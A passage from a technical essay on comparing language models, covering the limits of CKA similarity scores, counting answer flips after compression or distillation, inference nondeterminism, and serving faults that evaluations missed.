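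They then calculated a rank correlation between similarity and disagreement, with the sign chosen so that 1 means more similar pairs always disagree less and 0 means there is no relationship. The table shows the results for CKA on two language tasks. In MNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences are logically related, and in SST2 it is to classify whether a film review is positive. One column uses the representation of the token that the classifier receives, and the other uses the average of the representations over all tokens.

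| Task | Model | Classifier's token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | BERT | −0.01 | 0.33 |
| MNLI | ALBERT | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| MNLI | SmolLM2 | 0.12 | not tested |
| SST2 | BERT | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| SST2 | ALBERT | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SST2 | SmolLM2 | 0.50 | not tested |

With 45 pairs, a correlation must be about 0.3 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. CKA was therefore moderately informative on SST2, but on MNLI it had no detectable relationship with disagreement for two of the three models. Averaging over tokens on MNLI made CKA look like a better predictor for BERT and a much worse one for ALBERT.

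Second-order cosine similarity, which compares how each item relates to its nearest neighbours in the two models, had a correlation of 0.55 for BERT on MNLI, where CKA failed, but its correlations on SST2 ranged from −0.20 to 0.16. GULP, a distance designed to cover every regression task, had correlations between −0.16 and 0.13 wherever Klabunde and colleagues could compute it for the classifier's token.

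The results for images were even less consistent. These are the correlations between CKA and disagreement on two image classification datasets:

| Model | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.37 | −0.31 |
| ResNet34 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| ResNet101 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| VGG11 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| VGG19 | −0.24 | 0.37 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| ViT-L/32 | −0.02 | 0.80 |

More similar pairs of ResNet18 models disagreed less on one dataset and more on the other. The 0.80 for ViT-L/32 is also weaker evidence than it looks. CKA had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in accuracy between those models, and most other measures had similar correlations, so a few of the ten training runs were probably much worse than the rest.

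CKA predicted behaviour better on CIFAR-100 when Klabunde and colleagues compared the models' full class probabilities instead of their top predictions. The correlation rose for six of the seven architectures, including to 0.47 for ResNet34 and 0.81 for ViT-B/32. This makes sense, since a tiny change in probabilities can change the top prediction when two classes are nearly tied. But on ImageNet-100, the correlations with the difference in probabilities were still between −0.13 and 0.30.

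CKA also worked well in parts of the benchmark. In one test, Klabunde and colleagues added artificial marks to training images that gave away the correct label, with a different reliability for each group of models. They checked whether models from the same group had more similar representations than models from different groups. On ImageNet-100, CKA separated the groups perfectly for six of the seven architectures, including several where it was unrelated to disagreement. On the language tasks, it scored between 0.38 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. So CKA can sometimes detect a large, systematic difference in what models have learned even when it can't rank ordinary training runs by how often they disagree.

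Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first of the 24 measures for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. A measure can rank first for language and still have a correlation of −0.01 on a particular task.

### Language models that look most alike where they fail

The ReSi tests used BERT and ALBERT, which are old models, as classifiers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied 16 instruction-tuned language models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. They tested the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, which holds that different models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. If the hypothesis is right, we might expect models to be most alike on problems they solve.

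Usama and Chang gave the models 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (common-sense completion of short texts). They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model started to answer. Their main results are averages over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

The results were the opposite of what the hypothesis seems to predict. Mean CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on the problems that fewer models solved, at 0.645 compared with 0.584.

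They also divided the problems according to how each pair of models answered, and averaged CKA over layers in the middle of the networks:

| Problems included | Mean CKA |
|---|---|
| Both models correct | 0.897 |
| One correct, one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 |
| Same answer | 0.906 |
| Different answers | 0.951 |

In 83 of the 91 pairs, CKA was higher on the problems where the two models gave different answers than on the problems where they gave the same answer. Someone who used the higher score to guess where two of these models agreed would usually have guessed wrong.

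Usama and Chang suggest that this is related to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. On hard problems, the six models they examined spread their attention more evenly over the prompt. Spreading attention evenly amounts to averaging the prompt, which any model would do in much the same way. The correlation between the spread of attention and the number of models solving a problem was between −0.41 and −0.48, so the spread accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that number. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

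Similarity also depended strongly on the layer. They trained a probe on each model's activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and split the network at the first layer where the probe beat chance. The mean CKA was 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it, so a score from the earlier layers would miss a large divergence later on. But a low score in the later layers doesn't show that the models' answers differ, because Braun and colleagues proved that networks can compute the same function with very different representations. The paper that reports the 0.274 also reports a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", and the two figures are hard to reconcile unless the drop is confined to the last few layers.

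A further experiment tested whether the models use the information they share. A probe trained on one model predicted with 66% accuracy whether another model's answers were correct, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Usama and Chang then removed the directions that the probe relied on. This changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger test on problems that most models solved. Switching off a single attention head changed up to 63% of answers in one model, so the small effect was not simply because the answers were hard to change. Two models can apparently share information about a problem even when that information has little effect on either model's answers, although this test would miss information stored in a nonlinear form.

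### How solid the reversal is

The pattern varies by type of problem. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 for science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for common sense. For mathematics it was lower on hard problems, at 0.76 compared with 0.89 on easy ones (a difference of −0.122). Usama and Chang propose that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, but they offer this only as an after-the-fact explanation.

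The simple average of these four differences is 0.02, less than a third of the 0.067 difference for all problems together. A weighted average could be somewhat higher or lower, but the gap suggests that part of the overall effect comes from pooling the benchmarks. If the hard and easy groups contain different mixes of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, that alone can make their CKA differ.

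Similarity was still higher on hard problems (0.901) than on easy ones (0.839) when Usama and Chang added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The gap was larger among four base models, which had not had instruction tuning. Their similarity was 0.962 on problems that none of them solved and 0.827 on those that all four solved, a difference of 0.135, though the paper gives it as 0.117.

The paper also reports nearest-neighbour overlaps that are identical to three decimals whether the measure uses 5 neighbours or 10, which is unlikely. It gives CKA's variance as "below 0.008" when recomputed on smaller samples of problems. If read literally, that allows a standard deviation of 0.09, larger than the main effect. The general conclusion that high CKA doesn't indicate agreement is better supported than the exact size of the reversal.

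### Small samples in many dimensions

CKA is also biased upwards when a test has few items compared with the number of dimensions, as in the earlier example, where unrelated random vectors had a CKA of 0.976. The bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables of inner products, which hold each item's product with itself and are large in every model. Random vectors are an extreme case, because real representations usually vary much more in some directions than in others.

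To estimate the bias for real models, take $n$ items and two unrelated models. Let $T_X$ and $T_Y$ be the total variances of their representations, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the first model along its $i$-th principal component. The off-diagonal products average to zero in the numerator of CKA, which leaves

$$\|Y^\top X\|_F^2 \approx n\,T_X T_Y.$$

Each term in the denominator contains both the diagonal and the off-diagonal entries:

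$$\|X^\top X\|_F^2 \approx n\,T_X^2 + n^2 \sum_i \lambda_i^2.$$

Now define the effective number of dimensions as $D = T_X^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$. This equals the number of neurons if the variance is spread evenly over all directions, and is much smaller if a few components dominate. If both models have the same $D$, the earlier formula for random vectors holds with $D$ in place of the number of dimensions:

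$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{D}{D+n}.$$

Two models with nothing in common would get roughly these scores:

| Effective dimensions | 50 items | 200 items | 800 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 4,096 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Usama and Chang cite a paper by Murphy and colleagues on this bias, and say that centring the activations and checking the results with nearest neighbours make it less of a concern. Centring doesn't remove the bias, because the diagonal entries stay large. The neighbour check is more useful because, with 200 problems and five neighbours, two unrelated models would share only about 2.5% of their neighbours by chance.

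The bias probably doesn't explain the reversal. The hard and easy groups had 201 and 224 problems, and according to the formula, that difference in size could shift the score of unrelated models by at most 0.03. For the base models, the easy group was smaller (100 problems versus 173), so the bias should have raised its score, but its score was still lower.

The group sizes in the table of answers don't fit a sample-size explanation either. Based on how many models solved each problem, an average pair had about 242 problems that both got right, 230 that both got wrong and 328 that only one got right. If sample size were driving the scores, the largest group, where only one model was right, would have the lowest CKA, but it scored higher than the group where both were right. These sizes are averages and vary from pair to pair. The effective number of dimensions could also differ between easy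 and hard problems, which would affect the scores even in groups of equal size.

The bias matters more for another of the study's results. The models had a mean CKA of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less alike and that much of their similarity comes from the shared transformer architecture. But for 800 items and 4,096 evenly used dimensions, the formula gives 0.84 for models that share nothing. Random networks may use many more dimensions than trained ones, which alone would raise their score. Tang and colleagues, who used a corrected CKA, found instead that training made unrelated models more alike.

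We can't call a similarity score of 0.9 high until we know what unrelated or untrained models would score on the same items. One simple check is to shuffle the order of the items in one model and recompute the score. Shuffling destroys any real correspondence, so any remaining similarity comes from the sample size and the number of dimensions. Bias-corrected CKA should then be close to zero.

Artefacts can also lower a score. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, where a model looks up a vector for each token, and attribute it to the models' different vocabularies. But they took activations at the last token of each prompt. If every prompt ended in the same token, the embeddings within each model would be identical, and centring would reduce them all to zero, leaving no variation to compare.

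### How broad differences between inputs dominate a score

Test items often fall into obvious groups, such as mathematics problems and film reviews, which almost any language model will represent differently. If that difference accounts for much of the variation in the representations, two models can get a high CKA score simply because both separate the groups.

Suppose half the items belong to each group. In both models, the difference between the groups lies along one direction and has variance $a^2$. The variation within groups has a total variance of 1, spread evenly over $D$ dimensions, and is completely unrelated in the two models. With so many items that the sample-size bias is negligible,

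$$\text{CKA} = \frac{a^4}{a^4 + 2a^2/D + 1/D}.$$

With $D = 100$ and $a^2 = 1$, the group difference makes up half of the total variance and the CKA is 0.97. Even if it makes up only a fifth of the variance ($a^2 = 0.25$), the CKA is still 0.81. But the CKA within either group would be zero, because the two models' representations share only the distinction between mathematics problems and other items.

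The score is so high because the groups differ along one direction, while the variation within groups is spread over 100 small components that barely affect CKA.

Behaviour often depends on differences within groups of similar inputs. Two models that both distinguish questions about drug doses from requests for poems may still give different doses, because the dose depends on how each model represents one drug question compared with another. That variation hardly affects the overall similarity score.

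One remedy is to compute similarity within narrow groups, as *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* did with groups of 50 sentences. But small groups can inflate uncorrected scores. With 50 items and 500 effective dimensions, unrelated models would get an uncorrected CKA of about 0.91. Narrow groups therefore need a corrected formula or a shuffled baseline, and preferably more items.

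Broad groups may also have inflated some of the scores for problems on which models gave different answers. Two models that both get a problem wrong will usually give different answers in mathematics, where an answer can be any number, but will quite often choose the same option in a multiple-choice question. The problems with different answers therefore probably have a different mix of formats from those with the same answer. Computing the scores separately for each benchmark would show how much this matters.

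### From many pairs to one pair

These experiments report correlations over dozens of pairs of models, but the customer has only one pair. A strong correlation can be nearly useless for judging a single pair if it comes from a difference between two kinds of pair.

Suppose half the model pairs in an experiment consist of a trained and an untrained model, with an average CKA of 0.2 and disagreement on 90% of items. The other half consist of two trained models, with an average CKA of 0.8 and disagreement on 20%. Within each half, CKA and disagreement are unrelated, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 5 percentage points. Across all the pairs, the correlation between CKA and disagreement is −0.98. But for two trained models, knowing their exact CKA doesn't improve on a prediction of 20% disagreement.

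The correlation between similarity scores and behaviour depends on how widely the scores vary, even when the underlying relationship is the same. Suppose that disagreement between two models falls by 1 percentage point for every 0.01 increase in CKA, with random variation around that line that has a standard deviation of 5 points. If CKA has a standard deviation of 0.15 across the model pairs, the correlation is −0.95. If the standard deviation of CKA is only 0.02, the correlation weakens to −0.37. The typical error in predicting one pair's disagreement is 5 points in both cases.

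Bo and colleagues found that CKA tracked behaviour well, while Klabunde and colleagues often found that it didn't. Part of the reason may be that the first study included both trained and untrained networks, while the second compared models that differed only in their random seed. A company's comparison of a model with its compressed copy is more like the second study, because both scores and behaviour will usually vary within a narrow range.

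The best language result in the main ReSi tests, a rank correlation of 0.58 for ALBERT on SST2, still leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the values are roughly normally distributed and we choose two pairs of models at random, the pair with the higher CKA also has less disagreement in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. For SmolLM2 on MNLI, where the correlation was 0.12, the figure is 54%.

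The predictions also improve less than a correlation of this size might suggest. The typical error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the ordinary correlation. If pairs disagree on 15% of items on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, we can predict without any similarity score that about 95% of pairs will disagree on between 5% and 25% of items. With a score that has a correlation of 0.6 with disagreement, the range for a pair with an average score only narrows to between 7% and 23%.

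The number of pairs also overstates how much evidence there is. The 91 pairs in Usama and Chang's study come from 14 models, and the 45 pairs behind each ReSi correlation come from 10. One unusual model therefore affects 13 of the 91 pairs, or 9 of the 45.

A correlation across model pairs also doesn't show which items two models disagree on. The ReSi tests measure whether more similar pairs disagree less overall. Usama and Chang test whether a given pair is more similar on the problems where its answers match. Pairs with a higher CKA may disagree less overall even if each pair has its highest CKA on the problems it disagrees about.

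None of these four studies was designed to test whether CKA predicts how much a compressed model's answers differ from the original's. A provider could test this by compressing many models in different ways, measuring the CKA between each compressed model and its original, and comparing their answers directly. It could then publish a table showing the range of disagreement found at each CKA score. A customer whose model, prompts and compression method resembled those tested could use the table to turn a score of 0.98 into an estimate such as "between 1% and 6% of answers differ".

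## Comparing models item by item

A provider who can run both models on the same prompts can count how often their answers differ, and wouldn't need a table that converts CKA scores into disagreement rates. Comparing the answers directly avoids having to infer outputs from representations. It also gives a result for every item, so differences on separate items can't cancel out. The provider still has to decide what counts as a difference and work out how many of the differences come from the change of model.

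### Agreement and flips

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 700 | 100 |
| A wrong | 100 | 100 |

Each model gets 800 of the 1,000 questions right, an accuracy of 80%. The models are both right or both wrong on 800 questions, so their raw agreement is 0.80. The other 200 questions are flips, where one model is right and the other is wrong.

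Suppose two models each score 80% on a test of 1,000 questions. The number of flips, or questions that only one model gets right, can range from 0, if both miss the same 200 questions, to 400, if they have no mistakes in common.

Raw agreement here counts two models as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Their answers could differ on any of the 100 questions that both get wrong, so the share of identical answers could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80. Dutta and colleagues don't count a change from one wrong answer to another as a flip, partly because two models rarely produce exactly the same wrong text when the answer is free-form. Including these changes would have raised their counts by 19% on HellaSwag and 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Some customers should include them, such as those who use a model to route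 complaints, because sending a complaint to a different wrong department is a change in behavior.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models often agree even if they have nothing in common, because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a correction for this called error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues devised to compare image classifiers with people. If A and B made their mistakes independently, they would agree on this share of the questions:

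$$c_{\text{exp}} = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375.$$

This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer is right. For two models with 80% accuracy, kappa is 1 with no flips, 0 with 320 flips, and −0.25 with 400.

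Two models can have a positive kappa without working alike, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both models always get half the questions right, and each has an independent 60% chance of answering each question in the other half correctly. Their accuracy is still 80%, but they now agree on 76% of the questions, so kappa is 0.25. Shared difficulty alone could therefore account for much of the 0.375.

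Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. Goel and colleagues' own measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), uses both. For multiple-choice questions, the observed agreement is

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_A(o \mid x)\, p_B(o \mid x),$$

where $p_A(o \mid x)$ is the probability that model A gives to option $o$ on question $x$. This is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew one answer at random from its own probabilities. If every question has $m$ options, and $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct one, the agreement expected by chance is

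$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_A\, \bar p_B + \frac{(1-\bar p_A)(1-\bar p_B)}{m-1}.$$

CAPA then combines the two as kappa does. In the 1,000-question example, suppose there are four options and each model puts all its probability on one of them. Chance agreement is about 0.653. If the models choose the same wrong option on all 100 questions that both get wrong, CAPA is 0.42. If they choose different wrong options on all 100, it is 0.13. Error consistency is 0.375 in both cases.

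But CAPA is a poor test of whether two models are the same, because two identical models can have a CAPA of 0. This happens if both give the correct option a probability of 0.8 on every question and divide the rest evenly among the other three, since their observed agreement then equals the agreement expected by chance. Using CAPA to judge sameness therefore requires knowing what a model would score against itself. For a compressed copy of a model, the number of changed answers is easier to interpret.

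### Mistakes that different models share

CAPA is more useful for testing whether separately developed models fail in the same way. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. These models date from early 2025 or before, so we can't tell from this result whether the trend has continued in today's much more capable models.

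Shared mistakes matter when one model marks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A provider who uses a language model to judge a compressed copy's answers should therefore also check some by hand, particularly if the judge and the copy belong to the same model family.

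### Testing for equal accuracy

One statistical test for comparing two models item by item is McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. If $b$ questions are right only for A and $c$ only for B, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

In the example, $b = c = 100$, so the statistic is zero and the test detects no difference. This is the correct result, because the test compares only the two models' accuracy, which is equal here.

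*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version, which assumes that a flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss if the new model is no worse than the old one. With 200 flips, at least 113 must be losses for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Five flips are also enough if all of them are losses (p = 0.03). The test can therefore flag a replacement that differs from the original on five questions and pass one that differs on 200. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether accuracy has fallen.

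For that purpose, pairing the two models' answers to each question is much better than comparing two accuracy figures. If the models are equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{f/n}$, where $f$ is the share of flips and $n$ the number of questions. In the example this is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 if we wrongly treat the two scores as independent. The advantage grows as flips become rarer. With about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of only 0.3 points in a version of Llama 3.3 70B.

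They also reduced the compute the test needs by removing questions that were unlikely to flip. They ran the original Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with a little randomness and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the test nearly in half but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips in a 4-bit version. The flip rate rose from 21% to 31%, so rates from trimmed and full tests aren't comparable.

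### Flips after compression

The early evidence on flips came from Llama 2 and Yi models, which are now several generations old. Dutta and colleagues were puzzled that gains and losses balanced so well, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer on a four-option question makes it right only a third of the time. They attribute the balance to models being less confident in their wrong answers. On MMLU, the gap in probability between Llama 2 70B's first and second choices averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is therefore more likely to change a wrong answer, and one 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones.

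Dutta and colleagues also argue that flips matter even when accuracy does not fall, because compressed models with many flips did worse on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scored. A conversation gives small errors more chances to show than a multiple-choice exam, where accuracy depends on very little text.

Kübler and colleagues reject flips, or changes in whether an answer is correct, as a warning sign. One 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 8.7% of answers with no detectable loss of accuracy. Another version, which compressed the model's stored vectors for earlier tokens and its attention calculations, had almost the same flip rate (9.0%) but lost 0.79 points of accuracy. A fixed limit on flips would treat the two versions alike, which is a problem for someone who wants to protect accuracy. But a customer who needs the same answers as before would have reason to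 reject both.

The most detailed count comes from Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, who tested two Cloudflare models called Clef. These choose one option from a fixed list, for instance which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. On 31,275 public questions, a 4-bit version of the larger model got six fewer right than the original. Behind that difference were 1,000 changed decisions:

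| Change | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 436 |
| Wrong to right | 430 |
| One wrong answer to another | 134 |

Most of the changes occurred where the original model had low confidence. For the smaller Clef model, the top option had a probability below 0.7 on 16% of questions, and those questions accounted for 86–100% of the changes, depending on the compression method. This suggests using the compressed model for decisions where its confidence is high and sending the rest to the original. On the public questions, sending 17–18% of decisions to the original raised agreement to 99.5–99.7%. On the company's private data, reaching that level required sending 26–30%.

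For longer texts, one can give the original and compressed models the same preceding text and count how often their most likely next tokens differ. Felicio (2026) did this for 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. If 1% of tokens differ, and the differences are independent, a 200-token answer has a $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, chance of staying the same.

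Published reports rarely give token flips and more often give an average KL divergence. Felicio found that this average can be misleading when the figures come from different models or texts. Among pairs of compressed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, the model with the lower KL divergence had more flips in 11% of cases. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, ranked the models in the wrong order in only 1% of cases. It was also close to the flip rate, with a median ratio of flip rate to distance of 1.05.

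The problem with KL divergence again comes from averaging. For small changes, the chance of a flip is roughly proportional to the square root of a token's KL divergence. Suppose one text has a divergence of 0.01 on each of 100 tokens, and another has a divergence of 1 on a single token and 0 on the other 99. Both average 0.01, but the square roots add up to 10 in the first text and 1 in the second, so we'd expect about ten times as many flips in the first. Felicio's main experiments used simulated compression. In a test with real compressed models, the ratio for total variation fell below one on computer code for two models.

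### Flips after distillation

A distilled model can have similar accuracy to the model it was trained to imitate and still get different questions right. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of the Llama 3.1 8B base model whose makers had removed half its weights and then used distillation to recover the lost quality. Accuracy fell from 32.7% to 30.1%, but 21% of the answers changed between right and wrong. That means about 11.8% of all answers went from right to wrong and 9.2% from wrong to right, so the new model failed on more than a third of the questions that the original had answered correctly. Removing the weights may have caused much of this, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of distillation.

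As noted earlier, classifiers could almost always tell Mistral-NeMo's texts from those of a model distilled from it, which supports the same conclusion. Neither result measures how often an ordinary student model gives a different answer from its teacher. A provider offering a distilled replacement would have to count those differences on its own prompts.

### Models that disagree with themselves

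Some flips occur even when nobody has changed the model. Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but usually doesn't when a model runs on a shared server. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers round the result after each addition, so the order of the additions matters:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

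A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can affect the order in which the server adds numbers, so the same prompt can get slightly different token probabilities at different times. If two tokens are nearly tied, the model may choose a different one, and all the text after that point can then change.

In the lab's experiment, as described in lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. It produced 80 different texts. After the researchers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this fix adds about 34% to the running time in its own version and 61.5%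 in the original.

Counting distinct texts overstates how often short answers differ, since two long texts can differ by a word and still reach the same conclusion. When Kübler and colleagues repeated their benchmark run on the same Llama model, 1.3% of answers flipped. Different hardware or software raised this to 2.4–2.8%. None of these changes detectably reduced accuracy. A provider who found that 2% of answers flipped after compressing that model would have no grounds for blaming the compression.

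Blagojevich and Sunderland measured several of these sources on the same 2,400 decisions. The ranges in the table cover the different formats and programs they tried.

| What changed | Smaller Clef model | Larger Clef model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except a server restart | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Software, batch size or calculation method | 0.25–0.42% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Compression to 8 bits | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
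| Compression to 4 bits | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

The effect of 4-bit compression is clearly larger than the noise. At 8 bits, whether the effect exceeds the noise depends on the format. The mildest 8-bit version of the smaller model changed 21 decisions, while restarting a 4-bit version of the same model changed 20. These figures come from two related models on one device, in a preprint by the company that ran the tests, so they shouldn't be used as a noise floor for other systems.

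### Subtracting the noise

To find out how much of a difference the new model caused, a tester needs to run each model at least twice. Take a single question, and let $a$ be the probability that model A gets it right on any one run and $b$ the probability for model B. If the runs are independent, A and B flip with probability $a(1-b) + b(1-a)$. Two runs of A flip with probability $2a(1-a)$, and two runs of B with probability $2b(1-b)$. Subtracting the average of the two self-comparisons gives

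$$a(1-b) + b(1-a) - \frac{2a(1-a) + 2b(1-b)}{2} = (a-b)^2.$$

The excess is zero only if both models have the same chance of getting the question right. Suppose the original and the compressed model differ on 5% of questions, two runs of the original on 1%, and two runs of the compressed model on 2%. The average excess is $5 - (1+2)/2 = 3.5\%$. Comparing runs of the same model provides a baseline for the number of flips, although Kübler and colleagues argue that there is no principled one because flips occur even without a change of model.

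The same subtraction works for changes in answer as well as changes in correctness. One 4-bit version of the smaller Clef model differed from the original on 139 decisions when both ran on the same software. Restarting the original changed no decisions and restarting the 4-bit version changed 20, an average of 10, so the excess is $139 - 10 = 129$ decisions, or 5.4%.

Both models should run in the same program, because the effects of different changes don't simply add up. An 8-bit version of the smaller Clef model differed from the original on 51 decisions when both used the same program, but on only 47 when the original used another program, because some of the changes cancelled out. Comparing across programs and then subtracting a separate estimate for the change of program would give the wrong answer.

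The self-comparison also has to cover the conditions that vary in real use. Blagojevich and Sunderland started one 4-bit version of the larger model three times. The second and third runs differed from each other on 4 decisions, but each differed from the first on 22. A tester who compared only the second and third runs would have underestimated the noise by a factor of five.

Because the excess is a squared difference, small shifts in probability produce a very small excess. If a model's chance of getting a question right falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the excess on that question is only 0.01. When models sample their answers, self-disagreement is high and such shifts are common, so tests that compare many sampled responses to each prompt are better.

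### Serving faults that evaluations missed

Even a careful comparison of two models can miss problems that users experience if those problems come from how the company serves the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults of this kind that affected its Claude models during August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third was caused by a compiler bug that could drop the most likely token from consideration.

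The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After an unrelated change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% of them in the worst hour. Users who landed on a wrong server tended to stay there for their next messages, so some had repeated problems while others had none. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message misrouted.

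Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups didn't reveal the problems users were reporting. The company says it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations" and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An average score would also probably have missed the fault at first, when misrouting affected 0.8% of traffic. If misrouting lowered accuracy by 10 points on those requests, the overall score would fall by only 0.08 points, much less than the smallest loss Kübler and colleagues detected with about 20,000 questions.

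An item-by-item comparison on a separate test server would have missed it too, because that server would have had the right settings. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. The company's account is the main source for all this, including its statement that it never deliberately lowers quality to cope with demand.

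Complaints returned in 2026, this time because of changes to the products around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API through which developers use the model directly. Testing the model through the API would therefore have found nothing wrong. Each change also affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Customers who want to know whether a product still behaves as it did need to test that product.

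### Scoring each item's neighbourhood

Item-by-item comparison is also possible for representations. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, give every item its own score by checking whether it has the same neighbours in both models. As with CKA, they start from the tables of inner products between items, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. Row $i$ of each table records how similar item $i$ is to every other item in that model. The score for the item is the cosine between the two rows:

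$$\text{PNKA}_i = \cos\!\left( (XX^\top)_i,\ (YY^\top)_i \right).$$

In the earlier four-item example, where one neuron responded twice as strongly in the second model, the first item's row is $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ in one table and $(4, -4, 0, 0)$ in the other. The two rows point in the same direction, so the item scores 1. The other three items also score 1, yet the CKA is 0.86. The average of the item scores therefore needn't equal CKA, but Kolling and colleagues found the two were similar in practice.

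One study trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, then compared each pair's representations of 10,000 test images, one image at a time. Earlier studies of similar pairs had found a CKA, a single similarity score for a whole set of images, above 0.9. When the images were scored individually, an average of 710 fell below 0.85. The classifiers' disagreements were concentrated among these low-scoring images, most of which were also misclassified.

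A tester can therefore use pointwise scores to find the items most worth checking, even when nobody knows the correct answers. The scores can't replace checking the outputs because, like CKA, they leave out the readout. The tester also needs access to both models' activations, which customers of a commercial service don't have, and an item's score can change if the tester adds or removes other items.

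### Searching for disagreements

All these methods depend on someone having chosen items that reveal a difference. Another approach is to search for such items automatically. Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, look for changes to a text that one model ignores and another does not:

1. Choose a reference model and a sentence.
2. List small edits of one kind, such as replacing words with synonyms or swapping letters in the middle of a word.
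3. Search for the combination of edits that changes the reference model's output probabilities least.
4. Give the original and edited sentences to the second model, and check whether its answer changes.

The share of sentences on which the second model's answer stays the same measures shared *invariance*. Rawal and Toneva compared BERT with a distilled version and found that the distilled model had lost more of BERT's tolerance of typing errors than of its tolerance of synonyms. Agreement on ordinary, correctly spelled test sentences wouldn't have revealed this. The measure also depends on which model is the reference. Large models shared many of the smaller models' invariances, but only other large models shared the large models' invariances.

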